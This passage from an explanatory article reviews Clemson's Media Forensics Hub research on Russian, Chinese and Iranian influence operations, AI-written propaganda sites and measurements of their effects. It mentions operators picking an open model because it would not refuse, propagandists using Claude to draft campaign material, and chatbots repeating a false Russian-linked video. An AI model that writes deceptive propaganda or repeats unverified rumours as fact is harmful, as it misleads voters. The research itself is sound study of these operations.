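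Linvill and Warren thought it "highly unlikely" that a lone enthusiast ran the network, given the number of accounts, the care in their design and the skill required. The choice of a state law and two primaries did not suggest a foreign government either, so they considered a domestic campaign possible and perhaps likely. Their argument against a lone enthusiast is open to challenge because AI could run such a network almost automatically, as Elise Thomas, a researcher who found a similar but smaller pro-Trump network that autumn, pointed out. She wrote that it could "easily be the work of just one person", according to DW's *AI-driven bot network tried to help Trump win US election* (2024). The accounts Clemson studied do show signs of human design, such as banner images chosen to match the profile pictures, but one patient person could have done that over several months.

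Few people reacted to the posts. By mid-September 2024 the network had received 2,453 reposts, about one for every 53 posts, though a typical reply got several dozen views. Linvill and Warren compared the replies to yard signs, which passers-by see whether they want to or not. They were more concerned about what others could do with the same method. A cheap system had answered real users on whatever subject they raised, using a model chosen because it would not refuse. They also asked how many similar networks remained undiscovered.

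Investigators caught this network and DC Weekly partly because the operators did not read what their models wrote. An operator who deleted the stray notes would have left much less to find. The Hub's cases are therefore good evidence that these operations exist and of how they work. But they probably make the average operator look more careless than he is, and they cannot show how common such operations are.

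### China, Iran and Hungary in 2026

Two of the Hub's three reports in 2026 relied on a feature that lets X users see where an account is based and which regional version of the app it uses. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) studied accounts that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and posted AI-generated comments on local life and politics. According to the Australian news site Crikey, 27 of the accounts posed as Australians, 62 as Americans and 41 as Filipinos. The Australian accounts were stolen from real people. One posed as an anarchist in the Australian city of Ballarat, but in November 2025 it suddenly began posting about accusations of corruption against the president of the Philippines, as did accounts in the other two groups.

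Murray and her colleagues thought it "very likely" that the network came from China. Some accounts connected through what X labels the "China Android App", and eight carried information that pointed directly to China. One account posing as an American recommended a farmers' market with a picture that had the watermark of China's state broadcaster. The accounts' phrasing, word counts and use of hashtags also matched Green Cicada, a network of at least 5,000 accounts that the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) had described as experimental. This evidence does not prove that the Chinese government ran the network, and the Clemson researchers did not claim that it did. The accounts attracted little engagement.

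*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) appeared in March, less than two weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. It identified at least 62 accounts as affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Jerusalem Post breaks down 61 by platform, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. Thirteen accounts posed as progressive Latina women in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. The rest posed as people in Scotland, England and Ireland, many of whom supported Scottish independence or a united Ireland.

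Five accounts used the "Iran Android App" and ten the "West Asia Android App", and Instagram placed eight of its nine in Iran. The stronger evidence is that accounts in the network turned to Iranian war propaganda within 24 hours of the start of the war. Murray told Euronews (2026) that they had "completely pivoted" to footage of Iranian strikes. Real supporters of Scottish independence might object to the war, but they would not drop their own cause together overnight. The app labels show a country but not who employed the account operators. The Media Forensics Hub's earlier attribution of a similar network of fake British personas to the Guard Corps, in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (2024), supports the link to the corps.

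The Iranian posts showed no sign of being written by a language model, and some contained human-like mistakes. Linvill told PolitiFact that Iranian operators build accounts "by hand" and work them into particular communities over time. The X accounts had produced 59,403 original posts, and X suspended most of the accounts after the report came out.

On 10 April, two days before Hungary's parliamentary election, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *Hungary for more?*, described a campaign against the opposition leader Péter Magyar. They linked eleven invented stories to Storm-1516, including one in which Magyar used a humanitarian trip to Ukraine to divert $16.7 million in European aid. They also found 36 TikTok accounts, each with 10,000 to 80,000 followers, that had posted ordinary marketing until January 2026 and then switched to political content in line with Russian narratives. The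 accounts' links to Africa suggest that someone hired or bought existing audiences instead of building new ones. Murray and her colleagues connected the campaign to Russia through its stories and methods, and described the participating influencers only as "likely" paid.

Magyar defeated Orbán. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, judged in *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) that the Russian campaigns had limited reach compared with disinformation from Hungarians themselves, much of it from the governing party, Fidesz. Linvill did not expect the defeat to deter Russia. In Defense One's *Orbán’s loss won’t stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they’re beatable* (2026), he said that such efforts were cheap, had "very little downside" and would target Armenia next.

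### Congress, the platforms and access to data

The Hub works with government and military intelligence agencies, according to The Tiger, Clemson's student newspaper. This work drew the attention of Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Linvill told the paper that in the summer of 2023 the Hub had to hand over all its emails to Jordan's office.

Critics of research like this call it censorship by proxy. They say officials who could not lawfully silence Americans sent complaints to academics, who passed them to the platforms. Renée DiResta, who helped run a Stanford project at the centre of the dispute, responded in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (September 2026). She wrote that a State Department office had sent the project 15 relevant tips, that the researchers had thought nine worth passing on, and that none included a request to remove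 anything. The platforms then made their own decisions and ignored some of what they received.

The last point also holds for the Hub, since only Twitter and Facebook could suspend the accounts it reported. But that does not establish whether a centre that works with intelligence agencies chooses its subjects independently. The Hub has investigated operations that favoured friendly governments, including India's and Rwanda's. Linvill also worked with the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, on *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a study of a covert campaign against Iran's rulers. But none of the investigations on the Hub's lists concerns an operation by the American government, whereas DiResta's group at Stanford examined covert accounts run by Pentagon contractors.

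Thomas (2024) made a more practical criticism of attribution in this field, arguing that cases with a clearly identified state behind them are the exception and that speculation about the rest can do political harm by feeding people's existing biases. The Hub mostly allows for this in its published wording. It named no operator for the 686 accounts and stopped short of blaming the Chinese government for Green Cicada.

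Outside researchers now have less information about influence campaigns. The State Department has closed its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, and the platforms have largely stopped releasing the accounts they remove. DiResta's group published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024, many of them based on such releases. In late August 2026 X announced that it had identified a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, its first public takedown in years. DiResta noted that platforms can see login patterns and device details that outsiders cannot, but even these may not show who runs a network or whether it drew any attention. Linvill and Warren were once able to check their work against Twitter's full archive of IRA tweets, but Murray and Linvill had to rely on the location labels that X shows to any user when they studied the Chinese and Iranian networks.

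## Experiments, measurements of effect and present role

An account can post for years without changing anyone's opinion, so exposing an influence operation does not show that it had an effect. Political scientists have studied whether the IRA's tweets influenced voters, and the Hub has begun its own experiments and measurements.

### Russian tweets and the 2016 vote

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 campaign. The polling company YouGov surveyed them three times between April and the end of October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these users followed and used Twitter's lists of IRA accounts to find the IRA posts, including retweeted ones.

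They compared each person's early answers with the same person's later ones, so fixed differences between people could not distort the result. The questions covered eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, as well as how far apart people thought Trump and Clinton were. One measure of voting counted Clinton supporters who switched to Trump, chose a third party or stayed home, so it is relevant to the suggestion in Warren and Linvill's *Rolling Stone* essay that the trolls lowered turnout for Clinton.

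Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the IRA's posts and any of these outcomes. They estimated that the posts were associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. One reason may be that the posts were unevenly distributed. One per cent of the respondents had 70 per cent of them in their feeds, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed carried about four IRA posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

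The researchers could not assign Russian tweets to voters at random, and they knew which posts reached a user's feed but not which ones the user read. They studied only Twitter, so their result doesn't cover other platforms or the hacking of emails. It is still much better evidence about any effect on votes than anything in the archive of troll tweets.

### Teaching people to spot trolls

By September 2020 the Hub had released a free online game, the Spot the Troll Quiz. It shows eight social media profiles, some belonging to real people and some to the IRA. Players guess which are which and learn after each guess which details gave the account away, such as a lack of personal information or a picture of an attractive young woman. People have opened the quiz more than a million times.

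In *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023) tested the quiz on 2,847 Americans in the spring of 2022. Linvill and Warren were co-authors, so the quiz's makers were testing their own product, though the team registered its hypotheses in advance. One sample of 1,910 people matched the population on age, gender, region, ethnicity and party, and another 937 participants were aged 60 or over. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the quiz or play the video game Snake. Everyone then judged eight new Twitter accounts, of which four were trolls that Twitter had traced to Russia, Iran or Venezuela and four belonged to real people who had given permission.

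On average, quiz takers judged 4.25 of the eight accounts correctly, compared with 3.82 for Snake players. The difference is statistically significant but small, and someone who tossed a coin for each account would average four. The gain came entirely from recognising trolls. Quiz takers identified 2.62 of the four trolls, compared with 1.97 for Snake players, but only 1.61 of the four real people, compared with 1.85. The published scores imply that quiz takers mistook about 1.95 of the four real people for trolls, compared with 1.5 for Snake players.

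Mistaking genuine accounts for trolls matters more outside the experiment, where trolls are rare, because anyone who suspects half the genuine accounts they meet will accuse many real people for each troll they catch. Lees and colleagues pointed out that quiz takers still became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of account apart, and they left open how much general suspicion is healthy. The quiz also made people less confident that they could spot fakes, which its designers wanted, and slightly more doubtful of fake headlines. It did not change how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other one.

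The researchers also looked at 505 Twitter users who had posted their quiz scores in the autumn of 2020. In the days afterwards, these users retweeted about 26 per cent less. However, they retweeted no fewer of the accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by July 2022. The researchers used an account's disappearance as a rough sign of low quality. People who post their score in a disinformation quiz are an unusual group, so the result may not hold for other players.

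### DC Weekly before and after GPT-3

The Hub's investigation of DC Weekly, a fake Washington news site, gave its researchers a rare chance to study a working propaganda outlet that had adopted AI on a known date. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which Linvill and Warren co-wrote, compared the site before and after the change. The team had downloaded nearly all of its posts before anyone publicly exposed the site, and they analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

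Until 20 September 2023 the site copied its articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere, now mainly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article from the first day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had generated it. Other stray notes showed that the operators also had a model score possible source articles for importance, and that a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75.

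Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used its busier months as the baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious.

To measure the range of topics, they used a statistical model that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates what proportion of each article belongs to each one. They then calculated the entropy of those proportions:

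H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average score was 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it.

Wack and colleagues concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. However, they calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the scores, so the figure mainly shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site with thousands of single-topic articles on 28 different subjects would score zero. A second model provides better evidence of a change in coverage. It scored articles from June and October for how strongly they matched particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have affected the later scores, but the increases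 remained large after the researchers allowed for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

For the last part of the study, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. The researchers randomly picked ten from each period. Participants rated their agreement with the article's main point and the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in credibility.

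The survey does not prove that the two sets were equally persuasive, because a difference that is not significant could still be real. Its result does fit an earlier, larger experiment whose method it borrowed. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among those who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propagandists' claim. That rose to 43.5 per cent after an article by GPT-3 and 47.4 per cent after the original propaganda. When the researchers removed two of the 18 GPT-3 articles because they did not make the intended point, the gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer significant.

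These results don't contradict the finding on the 2016 vote. Being paid to read a whole article and immediately answer a question about it is very different from scrolling past a tweet months before an election.

Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else at the site had changed along with the software. The operators might have hired staff or received more money, and they did switch sources at the same time. The study is therefore good evidence that output grew when the site began using AI, but weaker evidence that AI alone caused the growth.

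### AI in influence operations since 2023

GPT-3 is now many generations out of date. In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. Storm-1516, the Russian operation that used DC Weekly, has moved beyond rewriting news. It uses AI to process the sound and pictures in its videos of false witnesses, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg counted more than 190 invented stories since August 2023 and found that the operation produced them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before. Cheaper production may partly explain the increase, as may the elections in Hungary and Armenia, which many of the stories targeted. Ukrainian intelligence says that a GRU unit paid for the AI tools, though Ukraine is not a neutral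 source.

Linvill's stated concerns about AI are mostly cost and detection. In the DC Weekly study, he and his co-authors warned that campaigns would keep getting cheaper and become harder to track, and called for ways to stop propagandists from using open-source models. The Hub had already found that the pro-Trump reply accounts in *Digital Yard Signs* used one such model, Dolphin.

So far the evidence supports the worry about cost more than the fear of irresistible propaganda. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recalled that many researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated. They instead found faster and larger production, much of it "AI slop".

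False stories now also reach people through chatbots. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia and was probably made with AI. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People who ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true may now hear it repeated by a source they trust more than an anonymous account.

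### How much of the conversation

In September 2026 Warren, Linvill and Saucier published *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Linvill and Warren's most direct attempt to measure an operation's effect. They studied eleven stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that President Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard or Cartier jewellery.

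The stories were easy to measure because they contained unusual words. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that nobody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelensky before the Russians did, and that nobody could discuss the story without using the word. Warren added that the researchers mostly needed counts of posts, not the posts themselves. Commercial social media monitoring software still supplies these counts for X, though X has made it harder for researchers to collect the posts.

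Take the story about a Bugatti sports car, which Storm-1516 released on 1 July 2024. For each week, the researchers counted the posts on X that contained "Zelensky", "Zelenskyy" or "Zelenska", and then the posts that also contained "Bugatti". Dividing the second number by the first gave the story's share of the conversation. They did this for the four weeks before the release, the week that began with it and the four weeks after, and repeated the process for the other stories. The result was 99 weekly shares, which they analysed with this equation:

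yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0 + B₁Week1 + B₂Week2 + B₃Week3 + B₄Week4 + eᵢₜ

In the equation, yᵢₜ is the share for story i in week t, aᵢ is that story's normal level before its release, and eᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Each B is the average rise across all eleven stories above their normal levels in that week. The researchers applied the same method to Google searches and to a broader measure, the share of posts that implied Zelensky was corrupt. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

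| Period | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal level | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| 1 week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| 2 weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 3 weeks later | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| 4 weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

Linvill rounds the first week's rise to 8 per cent of the conversation. X users posted about Zelensky roughly 75,000 times a day in this period, so the rise would amount to about 40,000 posts in an average week. The rise faded quickly. After the first week, the only statistically significant increases were in keyword posts one week later and in searches for two weeks. The Google column compares search-interest scores, not numbers of people, and some people probably searched to check a story they doubted.

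A keyword count includes posts that rebut or mock the story as well as those that spread it, so Warren and colleagues had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o sort a random sample of 40,000 posts about Zelensky into those that implied corruption, those that debunked such claims, and everything else. Over the whole period, 10.3 per cent implied corruption and 0.3 per cent debunked it. The share implying corruption rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent in the week of release, which would not have happened if the stories had mainly produced rebuttals or had merely replaced other accusations.

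Two research assistants classified 299 of the posts by hand, and the model agreed with their final labels 73 per cent of the time. It was usually right when it labelled a post as implying corruption, but it missed 42 per cent of the posts the assistants put in that category, often because it did not have access to an image or the earlier posts in a thread. If only 0.3 per cent of posts are rebuttals, a random 299 would contain about one, so this check is a poor test of how well the model recognises rebuttals. Their true share could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to reverse the result.

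The causal claim is strongest for the keywords, since it is hard to think of another reason for thousands of people to link Zelensky with a Bugatti in the same week. Accusations of corruption also rise with real news, and an operator might release a story when people are already arguing about aid to Ukraine. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that several spikes in such accusations did not coincide with any of the eleven stories.

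Fake accounts could have inflated the counts too. The researchers repeated the analysis of X without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, and the effects were as large or larger. The rise in Google searches also suggests that real people were paying attention.

The researchers calculate that the eleven stories together raised the share of accusations by about a tenth over the 78 weeks, or roughly one extra post in every hundred about Zelensky. They also suggest that, if Storm-1516's other stories were as effective, the operation accounted for 7 to 10 per cent of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. This estimate is much less certain, because they measured only 17 per cent of the operation's known stories, and stories that nobody noticed are less likely to be known.

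### Changing the conversation or changing minds

Linvill argues that a share of the conversation can matter even if nobody's beliefs change. He told Jackson that the Russians are "trying to change the conversation", and that this can sometimes be as powerful as changing someone's mind. Politicians often judge what their supporters want by what they talk about. If a false story fills the discussion, a politician may conclude that voters care about it and act accordingly. Communication scholars use the term agenda setting for the general process by which media coverage influences which subjects people treat as important.

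Warren and colleagues use the same idea to question studies like the one by Eady and colleagues. Someone whose feed contained no Russian posts may still have heard the story from a friend, in the friend's own words. Comparing people who received the original posts with people who did not would then miss much of the effect. Warren had raised a version of this problem in 2018.

An effect could escape detection for this reason, but that is not evidence that the IRA had one. The new study concerns a different operation, seven years later, and measures only the first step, from the invented story to public discussion. Nobody has shown the next step, that a politician changed position because of that discussion. Marjorie Taylor Greene and J.D. Vance repeated the yacht story, but that doesn't mean they would have supported aid to Ukraine without it. Linvill said that "any marketing company would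 be proud of" such a share of the conversation, but that share doesn't measure whether the story changed what people believed or did.

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, is more cautious. She gives recent examples of production: Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Russia's Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. She accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. Linvill's recent work is compatible with this, since he and Warren now measure attention and do not claim to have found a change in beliefs.

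Exaggerating the effect of influence campaigns also carries a risk. Eady and colleagues suggested that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, and so weaken their trust in elections. Warren and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger. The Hub is particularly exposed to this risk because national news organisations cover its reports, and more people see a headline about a Russian network than the sentence saying that few people replied to it.

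Their new study found that fact-checkers had examined nearly all of the eleven stories, often quickly, but that posts implying corruption outnumbered debunking posts on X by more than 27 to one. Warren and colleagues took this as a sign that fact-checking, a common remedy, is weak. The ratio shows that rebuttals were scarce on X, but the researchers did not measure how many people read a fact-check elsewhere and then decided not to share the story.

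### Position in late 2026

Linvill remains a professor at Clemson and co-director of the Hub. He was a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences in 2021, according to Clemson University, and became an Andrew Carnegie Fellow in 2026. Storm-1516 is still one of his main subjects. In the interview with Jackson, published on 6 December 2026, he said the operation had released new stories the week before.

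According to Carnegie Corporation, his fellowship project, "Polarization and the Role of Foreign Malign Influence", will examine how different governments try to deepen partisan division and undermine elections, what effect these efforts may have, and how to make online discussion more resilient. In October, during the 2026 midterm campaign, Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to methods from earlier elections.

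Polarization will be harder to measure than mentions of a Bugatti. Eady and colleagues found no sign that people with more IRA posts in their feeds came to see the 2016 candidates as further apart. Any effect may be slow or indirect, and Linvill would have to separate it from the effect of the much larger volume of partisan material that Americans produce themselves.
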